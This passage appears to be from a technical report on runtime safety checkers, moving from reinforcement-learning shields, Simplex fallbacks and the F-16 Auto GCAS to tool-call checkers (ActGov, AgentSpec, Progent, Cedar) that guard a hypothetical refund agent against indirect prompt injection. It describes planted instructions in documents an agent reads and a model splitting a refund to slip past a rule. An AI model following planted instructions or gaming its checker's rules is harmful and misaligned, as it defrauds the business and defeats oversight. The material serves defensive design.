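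If the agent is still learning, the builder has to decide what it should learn from a blocked action. The builder can punish the agent for the unsafe choice, or credit that choice with whatever reward the replacement action earned, which gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe choices. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent stops making unsafe choices. An organisation that trains a model behind a shield may therefore be unable to use the model safely without one.

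A shield could also interfere with learning. Many learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the best behaviour if the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. To keep such proofs valid, Alshiekh and colleagues require that the agent observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, and that the shield use a fixed method to pick a replacement when the agent proposes no safe action.

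The water tank illustrates the first condition. When the agent asks to close the valve, the result depends on whether the valve has been open for three seconds. If the agent observed only the water level, the same request at the same level would sometimes close the valve and sometimes not. The agent needs no extra information if the shield's decision depends only on what the agent already observes, as it does for the vehicle with prompt brakes. Either way, the proofs guarantee only the best behaviour that the shield permits.

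### Experiments with shielded learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. The software computed the shields for the grids, the car and the tank in about two seconds or less.

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid contained bombs that it could not stay on for more than two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only unshielded robots earned negative rewards. In the grid with the opponent, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path.
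- **Driving around a block.** The shield used only which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation and left the score unchanged.
- **The water tank.** Agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

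These results suggest that a shield can speed up learning, since the agent spends less time on disasters. But the test conditions favored the shield. In the grid worlds, its model of the environment was exact. In *Seaquest*, the shield read the oxygen level and the depth directly from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe.

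### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields described so far block any action that could end badly, even if the chance is one in a billion. In many environments every available action carries some risk, so no such shield exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds probabilities to the model and compares each action with the safest one available.

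For an action a in state s, let p(s, a) be the probability of eventually reaching a bad state if the agent takes a and then makes the safest possible choices. Let p*(s) be the smallest such probability among the actions available in s. The builder picks a number δ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows a if:

δ · p(s, a) ≤ p*(s)

With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5 it allows an action that is up to twice as risky as the safest one. Because this limit is relative, the shield allows an action with an 80 per cent chance of disaster if the safest action has a 40 per cent chance. But if some action carries no risk, the shield blocks an alternative with a risk of one in a million.

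Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN. They learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, then computed the risk of being caught in the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won over 300 training games from 4 to 84 per cent. With two ghosts the share rose from 4 to 40 per cent, and with three from 1 to 7 per cent. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The ghosts could slowly surround the player, and a shield that computed risk only ten steps ahead could not prevent this.

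In a simulated warehouse, the agent drove a fork-lift among other fork-lifts. The share of successful runs rose from 16 per cent without a shield to 71 per cent when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. The agents in both tests were simple and did poorly without a shield, so the gains are over a weak baseline.

A longer horizon might not have helped, because the model of the ghosts was an estimate and, as Jansen and colleagues note, its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. They also suggest temporarily lowering δ when the agent stops making progress. This may be sensible in a game, but in a business it would mean relaxing the safety rule whenever the rule blocked progress.

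The formula is applied to each action separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose an agent makes ten choices, each between an action with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and one with a 2 per cent chance. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the riskier action every time. An agent that always took it would have an 18 per cent chance of disaster overall, compared with just under 10 per cent for one that always took the safer action. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely.

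In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) looked for a shield that does cap the total risk and proved that any such shield involves a trade-off. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to arrive at either of two junctions. Each junction has a safe road and a road that ends in a crash, and the owner accepts a 50 per cent risk of a crash. A driver who would take the bad road at only one of the junctions is acceptable, whichever junction it is, but a driver who would take it at both is not.

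If the driver picks the bad road at the first junction, the shield can't determine what the driver would have done at the second. Blocking the choice interferes with one acceptable driver, but allowing it means the shield has to block the bad road at the second junction, which interferes with the other. Schneider's monitors have the same limit with rules about secrets.

Heck and colleagues offer shields that make different compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else, so it never blocks an acceptable agent but doesn't fully guarantee the cap. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst and guarantees the cap, but in their tests it allowed no more actions than a classical shield.

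The more promising design starts with a strict shield and goes through a log of past behaviour, permitting each logged action if the total risk stays under the cap. In experiments, it was significantly more permissive than the other safe shields, though it can need a very large log. It would suit an organisation with years of records from an entrenched model. However, the permissions would reflect how that model behaved. A replacement would be just as safe behind the shield, but many of its acceptable actions might be blocked until the shield was updated from a new log.

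Larkfield would face another obstacle, since the shields of Heck and colleagues take as input the probability that the agent will choose each action. A company that rents a language model receives a finished tool call, and the vendor may not supply the probabilities of the other calls the model could have made.

### More states and poorer sensors

With 100 possible distances and 10 possible speeds, the vehicle has 1,000 states. A second vehicle with its own distance and speed raises that to a million, and a third to a billion. Builders keep the number of states manageable mainly by leaving out details. Jansen and colleagues dropped the record of which dots PAC-MAN had already eaten, because it affects the score but not the danger. This reduced one maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12. They then computed the shield in pieces of around a million states and treated each ghost separately, which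 assumes that the ghosts don't coordinate. The largest maze still took about six hours on one processor core.

A shield also needs information about the vehicle's current state, and that information may be inexact. Suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by one metre and reads 6 at speed 3. The true distance might be 5, and holding speed would then leave the vehicle 2 metres from the wall when it needs 3. So the shield can allow only braking, even if the reading is exact. To compute such a shield, software has to consider sets of states that fit the readings, and even ten states can form 1,023 non-empty sets. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the problem into smaller models that share information and that a computer can work on in parallel. They report that this makes synthesis faster and preserves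 the shield's properties.

Other recent work aims to reduce the builder's dependence on a hand-written model. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield for a restricted class of environments. As data comes in, the method uses one batch to propose a larger safe region and adopts it only if a calculation on separately collected data confirms it. The method still needs an initial safe region. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also deals with learned models, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents that learn from recorded data.

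Pranger and Könighofer (2026) argue in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the main obstacle to using shields is the lack of accessible software. Their library connects shield synthesis to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments, and includes ready-made models for a family of small grid worlds. This should help researchers a great deal. For a company like Larkfield, writing the model would probably still be the hard part, because nobody sells a ready-made model of its customers, payment systems and inspectors.

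### Training under a shield and shielding a frozen model

Most of the experiments above involved agents that were still learning. An entrenched model is usually frozen, meaning nobody is changing it any more, so a shield has a different effect.

Suppose the vehicle's owner wants it to stop 2 metres from the wall. An agent that trains under the shield can learn from rewards to brake early and stop in the right place. With a frozen controller that always proposes to accelerate, the shield blocks every proposal from d = 6 and v = 3 onward. If the shield holds speed where that is safe and otherwise brakes, the vehicle moves 3 metres, then 2, then 1, and stops at the wall. The shield chooses every action, and its rules don't specify where the vehicle should stop, so the vehicle avoids a crash but drives past its goal. It will stay at the wall while the controller keeps proposing to accelerate.

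*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses simulated systems, including a cruise control and an oil pump, to compare shielding an agent during training with adding the shield only afterwards. (It calls these "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding", a different distinction from Alshiekh and colleagues' two shield placements.) Agents trained under the shield learned near-optimal strategies within its limits. When the shield was added only after training, its corrections could reduce performance more, because the agent might be relying on an unsafe strategy that conflicted with the shield. These were small control problems, and the effect may be much larger or smaller for a language model, but the explanation should apply to any frozen agent whose learned strategy conflicts with its shield.

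The PAC-MAN scores come from training with the shield switched on, so they combine the benefit of being rescued from ghosts with the benefit of learning from longer games. A frozen agent would get only the first benefit, and a buyer can't tell from the experiment how large that is.

Bloem and colleagues, whose components were all frozen, recorded a case where a correction caused a delay. They planted a fault that made their arbiter miscount a data transfer and begin the next one too early. The shield blocked the early start, but the arbiter received no signal of this and behaved as if the new transfer were under way. It waited for that transfer to end before starting another, which lost some time but never broke the rule.

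A language-model agent is somewhere in between. Its weights are frozen, but it can read a message saying that its last proposal was refused, and it may then propose something better. It may not remember the refusal in the next conversation. If Larkfield's model tends to promise refunds that customers' limits can't cover, the shield will have to block such promises every day for as long as the company keeps the model.

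## Handing over to a trusted fallback

When Larkfield's checker blocks a refund, the customer still has a broken chair, so something other than the model has to take over. Control engineers have studied this handover for decades, because a machine in motion needs continuous control.

### Using simplicity to control complexity

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. Switching logic hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

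Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with programs that sort a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or alter items, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

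Software often can't determine whether a command to a moving machine is correct, but it can more easily determine whether the simple controller could still recover after that command. Simplex rejects a command if recovery might become impossible and otherwise allows it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one whose control laws come from the older 747. The aircraft should therefore stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The drawback is that the fallback's limits also restrict the better controller.

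An alternative would be to build several complex controllers and let them vote. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of teaching slides based on Sha's, gives an argument against this. It assumes that a program with complexity C, on which a team has spent effort E, works without failure for a time t with probability:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here k is a constant. Suppose a team could build one controller that is 90 per cent reliable. If it divides the same effort among three equally complex controllers, each is 73 per cent reliable, and the chance that at least two work is 82 per cent. If it spends half the effort on a complex controller and half on a fallback with a tenth of the complexity, the chance that at least one works is 99.6 per cent. These figures assume independent failures and a perfect switch, and the formula is a rule of thumb, not a result derived from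 measurements. It still gives Larkfield a reason to prefer a simple fallback to a second language model.

### Deriving the switching condition

Like a shield, the switching logic has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. It resembles a shield's winning region but depends on what one particular fallback can do.

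Let d be a vehicle's distance from a wall, v its speed, and b the deceleration that the fallback can rely on. Stopping takes v²/(2b) metres, so the vehicle is recoverable if:

d ≥ v²/(2b)

If the switch waited until the two sides were equal, it would act too late. Let τ be the longest time from one measurement until the brakes can act on the next one. During that time, the unverified controller might accelerate at its maximum rate, a. The vehicle would travel vτ + aτ²/2 metres and reach a speed of v + aτ before it began to brake. The unverified controller may therefore stay in charge only if:

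d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The sensors may also be wrong. Suppose they report a distance D that could be too high by e, and a speed V that could be too low by f. The switch has to assume the worst of both:

D ≥ e + (V + f)τ + aτ²/2 + (V + f + aτ)²/(2b)

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2. By the first formula, it needs 10 metres to stop. With a reaction time of half a second, it needs 17.4 metres. If the measured distance may also be wrong by 1 metre and the measured speed by half a metre per second, it needs 19.7 metres. With the same brakes, delay and sensor error nearly double the distance at which the fallback must take over.

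*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses the same principle, shrinking the recoverable region by the largest change that can occur in one control period. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a less cautious method that predicts the next state from the command the unverified controller proposed, so the switch doesn't have to assume full acceleration every time.

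The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the condition holds again, control may flip back and forth many times a minute, which wears out machinery and unsettles passengers. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues return control only when the system has enough margin for several control periods. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking*, the fallback instead stays in control long enough to stabilise the vehicle.

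Few systems have a recoverable region as simple as this vehicle's. Engineers often approximate this region with an ellipsoid, an oval extended to many dimensions. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), checking against a fixed ellipsoid takes little computation but is too cautious for systems whose behaviour is far from linear. The alternative is to simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the current state at every step. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that simulation works better in changing surroundings but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

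Larkfield can apply the same reasoning to its weekend refund limit. Suppose the limit is $50,000, the total the checker reads may be up to an hour old, and the agent can issue at most $10,000 in refunds an hour. The checker must then hand over to the clerks when the reported total reaches $40,000. If the payment system updates the total only once a day, the agent could issue $240,000 between updates, and no switching point would be early enough.

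### When nobody can verify the fallback either

For many systems, nobody knows how to build a verified fallback that performs acceptably. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs.

At each step, the main controller proposes one command. A backup controller, which may also be faulty, adds commands that should lead to a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely. The checker simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the checker stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe or arrives too late, the checker discards it and carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. That whole sequence was safe, so the rest of it is still safe.

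The safety proof follows this reasoning step by step. It assumes a safe sequence at the start, a correct checker and an accurate model of the system, but nothing about either controller. The proof would hold even if the checker rejected every new sequence. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which gives conditions under which the main controller keeps control throughout. The main controller's commands must always leave a way to stay safe, the backup must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the checker must accept every safe sequence.

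In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The checker rejected the proposed commands 10 times, and all the robots arrived without getting closer than 1.724 units, against a required 1.7. In another, F-16 fighters flew towards each other with neural networks as the backup controller. The networks came from a system intended for encounters between two aircraft:

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex (limit 1,500 feet) |
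|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

With three aircraft, the networks alone allowed a near collision (a horizontal separation below 500 feet). With four, they kept the aircraft safe but sent them on much larger detours than necessary, so the checker improved performance as well as safety.

A margin of half a foot is useful only if the model is accurate to within half a foot. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues describe tests with sensor errors and disturbances only for the robots. Their extra calculation took about 2 milliseconds on the robots, but speed may be a greater problem for the aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran at 55 times real time for each aircraft, which is less than four times real time for all 15 on one processor. The controllers chose new commands every two seconds. A real system would probably need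 faster code or more processors.

### The system that pulls F-16s away from the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues' account of the incident.

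Auto GCAS is a checker around a human pilot. It simulates its recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and compares the simulated path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system takes control. The F-16 version always rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5g. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and it matches what pilots learn in training.

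The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing unless it can establish both that there is danger and that it would help.

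This is the opposite of Cedar's rule of denying any request without explicit permission. At Larkfield, a wrongly blocked refund usually means a delay, so denial is a sensible default. In a fighter close to the ground, an unnecessary manoeuvre could cause an accident. One pilot also told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

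In a 1995 study to decide what counted as a nuisance, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Researchers measured how much time remained at that point before the system's own manoeuvre would have been too late to avoid the ground, and used the results to choose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a recovery that starts with less time remaining shouldn't annoy anyone. For low flying, pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety buffers, which gives less protection.

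Before Auto GCAS, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics on Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page. Kamlet (2018), in *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation*, reported that more than five F-16 pilots credited the system with saving them. *GCAS Introduction* reports no such F-16 accidents in the more than eight years since installation. This is a before-and-after comparison for one type of accident, so better training might explain part of the drop. But an unconscious pilot can't pull up, and it is hard to see what else would have saved the student over Arizona.

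The F-16 case supports wrapping a controller that nobody can replace or verify, but it offers less support for wrapping a language model. The ground doesn't move, engineers understand how an F-16 flies, and one manoeuvre, pulling up, deals with almost every emergency the system covers. Larkfield has no single fallback action that works in so many of its emergencies.

### What an aviation standard accepts

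ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out how a checker can replace the usual evidence about a component, mainly for drones. The component may be a machine-learning system or a commercial product without available source code, and its supplier doesn't have to show that it was developed to aviation standards. The designer instead has to show this for everything around it: the software that validates incoming data, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

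A safety assessment determines how rigorous the evidence for these parts must be. The designer must also measure every delay between sensing a problem and completing the recovery, and detect failures in the checker itself. ASTM treats the system as covered only in conditions where both a monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can handle it, and it forbids using the system in any other conditions.

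ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function and owners to upgrade the unverified component with less recertification. It also advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and warns them against using a checker to make up for a poorly designed component. Hobbs and colleagues agree that a checker doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

Following F3269 doesn't amount to approval by a regulator. ASTM said in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such components, and it expected its standard to help fill that gap. An employee of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, helped Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write a paper on the thinking behind the revision. According to FAA-sponsored research on collision avoidance for light aircraft, regulators must assure a minimal probability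 of unsafe behaviour while limiting nuisance activations. Evidence that a monitor catches every danger would therefore not be enough if the monitor also activated too often when there was no danger.

### Choosing a fallback for the refund agent

A software agent can usually wait, so its owner has more fallback options than an aircraft designer does. When Larkfield's checker rejects a proposal, it could stop there, send the model the reason so it can revise the proposal, refer the proposal to a clerk, or start a fixed procedure.

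Refusing is the simplest fallback to verify. It suits requests that no revision could make acceptable, but a customer whose valid claim is refused has to start again by herself.

Returning the reason for a rejection to the model is fast and often works, because a language model can read that the amount exceeds the order value and correct it. The checker applies the same rules to the revised proposal, but the model could still exploit a gap in them. If the checker rejects $480 for a $430 order, the model might request $430 for that order and $50 for a lamp the customer also bought, and both requests could pass. Larkfield should therefore allow one revision per complaint and then send the case to a clerk. Some reasons, such as a fraud flag on the account, should stay private.

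A clerk can judge cases that the rules don't cover, but this takes staff time. A clerk who sees only the model's summary may approve the model's mistake, so the clerk should also see the order record and the customer's own words. ASTM requires a recovery function to be available when the monitor selects it. If Larkfield's clerks work only on weekdays, cases handed over on a Sunday will wait in a queue until Monday.

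A fixed procedure resembles Sha's slow sorting program. If the delivery company's record shows that the chair arrived damaged, ordinary software can refund the price paid without using the model. The procedure covers few claims, but Larkfield could verify it thoroughly.

| Rejected proposal | Fallback | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $480 for a $430 order | Return the reason and allow one revision | The order record contains the correct limit |
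| $430 to a different card | Ask a clerk | The old card may have expired, or someone may be committing fraud |
| Second request after a payment timed out | Look up the first payment by its reference number | The first payment may have gone through |
| Refund for an order that was already refunded in full | Refuse and explain | No revised refund would be acceptable |

The choice also affects lock-in. If the clerks can process every refund, Larkfield can keep trading when the vendor withdraws the model, although more slowly. If Larkfield cuts the team until it can handle only the rejected cases, the fallback will seem adequate until the model is withdrawn. Larkfield could test whether the clerks can process every refund by switching the agent off for an afternoon.

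### When stopping is unsafe

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues note that a car can pull over, but a group of fast aircraft needs a different safe state, such as flying in non-intersecting circles until people can intervene. Refusal works for Larkfield only because a complaint can normally wait.

Stopping after a rejected action doesn't work halfway through a job. Suppose the agent sends a driver to collect a customer's broken chair and then requests her refund, which the checker rejects. The customer now has neither a chair nor her money. Each of the checker's decisions was correct, but stopping between the two steps left her worse off than either finishing or never starting.

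Black-box Simplex suggests a solution. Before the checker allows the collection, it should confirm that Larkfield has an acceptable way to finish the job, and store that plan. If the refund would pass every rule, the checker can reserve the money before the driver leaves. Otherwise, a clerk has to accept responsibility for the case first. To do this, the checker needs a model of the whole job, including what happens if the driver finds nobody at home.

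### When nobody can undo the action

Every switching condition works only if the fallback still has time to change the outcome. If a payment is sent immediately, that time ends when the checker allows the payment.

Larkfield can sometimes create such an interval. If it sends approved refunds to the bank at six each evening, a clerk has until then to cancel any that look wrong, and a burst of claims about wobbly legs may show up before the money leaves. This makes customers wait a few hours longer. The company can also mark a record as deleted and keep it for 30 days before erasing it.

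This doesn't work for messages that customers need at once. If the agent tells a customer that her claim is invalid, a correction the next day may come after she has thrown the chair away. Larkfield could require a clerk's approval before the agent sends any final rejection, but let it send acknowledgements and questions freely. Clerks would then spend their time on the messages that are hardest to correct later.

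## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

Larkfield's agent decides what to do by reading text, much of it written by strangers. A damage report from a delivery company may contain an instruction that the agent follows as if Larkfield had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Several recent checkers aim to stop it by examining the tool call that the agent proposes afterwards, so they don't have to recognise the planted instruction.

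### One refund call and two sources for a card number

Suppose Larkfield lets customers name a different card for a refund, because old cards expire. The agent reads a complaint about order 4417 and the delivery company's damage report, then proposes to refund $430 to a card ending in 8821. A deterministic checker, which always gives the same answer for the same input, would handle the call in four steps:

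1. It intercepts the call before the payment system receives it.
2. It extracts the arguments (order, amount and card) and the relevant history, such as which text contained the card number and whether an approval is still outstanding.
3. It evaluates Larkfield's rules against these facts.
4. It allows or denies the call and reports the decision to the agent.

The refund does not exceed the price paid, and there is no earlier refund. The checker allows the call if the customer typed the card number in her message, and denies it if the number appears only in the damage report. The call's arguments are the same in both cases, so a checker that used only the arguments would have to make the same decision in both.

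ActGov, the checker from Zhang and colleagues, works this way and relies on a language model to judge where the card number came from.

### How ActGov turns a history into a finite record

A conversation can be any length and contain any text, so nobody can test a rule against every possible conversation. Zhang and colleagues therefore reduce the conversation to a record of answers to a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers. The question about the source of a tool-call argument has six: the user named it, a trusted document contained it, the agent derived it from the task, untrusted content supplied it, the model made it up, or the source is unknown.

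In the published catalogue, the language model directly answers only four kinds of question, including where each argument came from. Software answers the rest, either directly or by combining other answers with "and", "or" and "not". For example, it can establish whether a payee that the agent found through a lookup is valid for the current task.

Three questions (the source of the card number, whether the task permits refunds, and whether an approval is outstanding) would give 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible records, and a person could check the rules against each one by hand. The real catalogue has dozens of questions, which give far too many combinations to check by hand, but still a finite number.

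The reduction discards information, so any two conversations that produce the same record get the same verdict, however different they are. The checker could still enforce Larkfield's daily limit if software kept the running total and recorded only whether the new refund fits within it, but it would still miss the bank dispute.

### What the solver proves and what the tests measured

In ActGov, a language model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of legitimate tasks and records of past attacks. The attack records may only lead to tighter rules, never to new permissions. Before anyone deploys the rules, the solver Z3 tests them against each required safety property A. It searches for a record r and a verdict v that satisfy:

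Possible(r) ∧ Rules(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

The format allows the record r, the rules give it the verdict v, and that verdict breaks the property. Suppose the property is that no money goes to a destination supplied by untrusted content, but the rule that enforces it applies only to destinations labelled "payee". Z3 could then return a record with an untrusted source, the label "unknown" and the verdict "allow". Someone then has to repair the rule and repeat the search until it finds no such record. Z3 runs before deployment, so the running checker only has to evaluate fixed rules.

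The proof covers the rules but not the language model's answers, so how well the whole system stops attacks is a matter of measurement.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with planted instructions in the data that the agent reads. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which the agent legitimately has to follow some instructions from third parties. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds with human review, using half of the attack cases, and the tests used the other half. With four models as the agent, 3.1 to 6.9 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without a checker, and none succeeded with ActGov. On AgentDyn, the highest rate fell from 11.1 to 0.7 per cent.

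The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell, by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and by 0 to 17 on AgentDyn. Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, which a benchmark can't measure.

The rules were also specific to the tasks they came from. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the model's task completion rate fell from 77 per cent without a checker to 10 per cent. Applying the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo reduced completion from 88 to 22 per cent. ActGov errs towards refusing unfamiliar work. This is the safer error, but Larkfield would need another round of rule-writing before its agent could handle replacements.

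ActGov also poses a problem for Larkfield because it trusts the user's instruction and distrusts everything the agent reads later. This suits an assistant that works for its user, but Larkfield's agent works for Larkfield, and its user is a customer who may be lying about the chair or using a stolen account. Larkfield would have to treat its own standing instructions as the trusted task and the customer's message as untrusted. Since the order number comes from that message, the rules would have to accept it only after software had matched it to the customer's account.

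### Rules on single calls

Many checkers judge each call mainly by its name and arguments. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. Conditions can refer to earlier steps, but many of the published rules need only the proposed action.

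Wang and colleagues define precisely what a rule does when it is triggered, but they don't prove that a set of rules makes an agent safe. The evidence for safety comes from tests in a simulated household, where a robot without rules carried out many hazardous instructions, including 69 per cent of those that would damage property. With the rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants, which prevents it from pouring water on a laptop.

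The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the perfect score shows that the language can express such rules, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle hazards that nobody listed. In a test on risky programs, the rules flagged 333 for inspection, and the researchers let 58 of them run because they were harmless. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote flagged 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

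Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a checker that adapts its rules to each task. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted calls, and the checker blocks all others. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates to the list. For order 4417, the first list might allow the agent only to look up and refund that order. After the lookup, an update could restrict the refund to $430 and the original card.

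A manipulated model might propose a looser list, so Z3 compares each update with the current rules. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The checker applies a new policy P′ automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update can take effect without approval only if every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink between approvals. The proof doesn't show that the first list was right or that whoever approves an expansion makes a good decision. It also doesn't protect against attacks that use only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

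On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while the agent stayed about as useful. The first list alone reduced it to 2.5 per cent, so most of the measured benefit came from a language model's skill at writing the list, and nobody has proved anything about that skill. The proved guarantee did not restrain the updates in this experiment, because the software approved every expansion of the list to imitate a careless user.

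*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to filter malicious instructions out of what the tools return. The objection holds when approval is automatic. If a person has to approve each expansion of permissions, a manipulated model can request one but can't grant it. Only 6 per cent of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could realistically review them all, although a busy reviewer might start approving them without reading them.

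### What Cedar's proofs leave to the author of the rules

Progent's proof covers an algorithm, and its software uses ordinary libraries to apply the rules. Amazon's Cedar, which Larkfield could use to write the same kind of rules, has machine-checked proofs about the rule language, including one that a rule forbidding an action always overrides rules that permit it.

Disselkoen and colleagues also proved that Cedar's validator is sound. The validator checks rules before anyone uses them, looking for mistakes such as comparing an amount of money with a piece of text. Soundness means that rules that pass cannot later cause the kinds of error the validator is supposed to exclude. The team found the four bugs from the proof work while modelling the validator and proving it sound. They considered running code compiled from Lean, which would have avoided the gap between the proved model and the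 Rust program. They decided against it partly because Lean compiles to C, where a compiler bug could create a security hole.

*Cedar* (2024) describes a sound and complete translation of rules into logic, so a solver can compare two sets of rules exactly. Suppose one version of Larkfield's rules permits refunds under $500 and another permits refunds of $500 or less. The solver could report that they differ on a refund of exactly $500, but not which version Larkfield wants.

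Whoever writes the rules has to make that decision, and many others. Cedar receives the amount, the price and the customer's running total from Larkfield's software, and the proofs hold whether or not those figures are true. A proved rule language removes one source of error for Larkfield, but probably not the largest.

### Rules over sequences of calls

Some sequences of tool calls are harmful even though each call looks harmless. For example, a transfer may be dangerous only because of where the payee's details came from, or a deletion only because nobody approved it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general rules about a run's history could catch such cases. The rules were written in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with variables for particular people or objects and with limits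 on elapsed time. The program MonPoly checked recorded runs against these rules, and no agent ran during the study.

The researchers applied five general rules to GPT-4o's recorded runs on AgentDojo and to STAC, a set of 483 attacks carried out through chains of tool calls. Each rule requires prior approval for one class of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings.

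| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo runs, no attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

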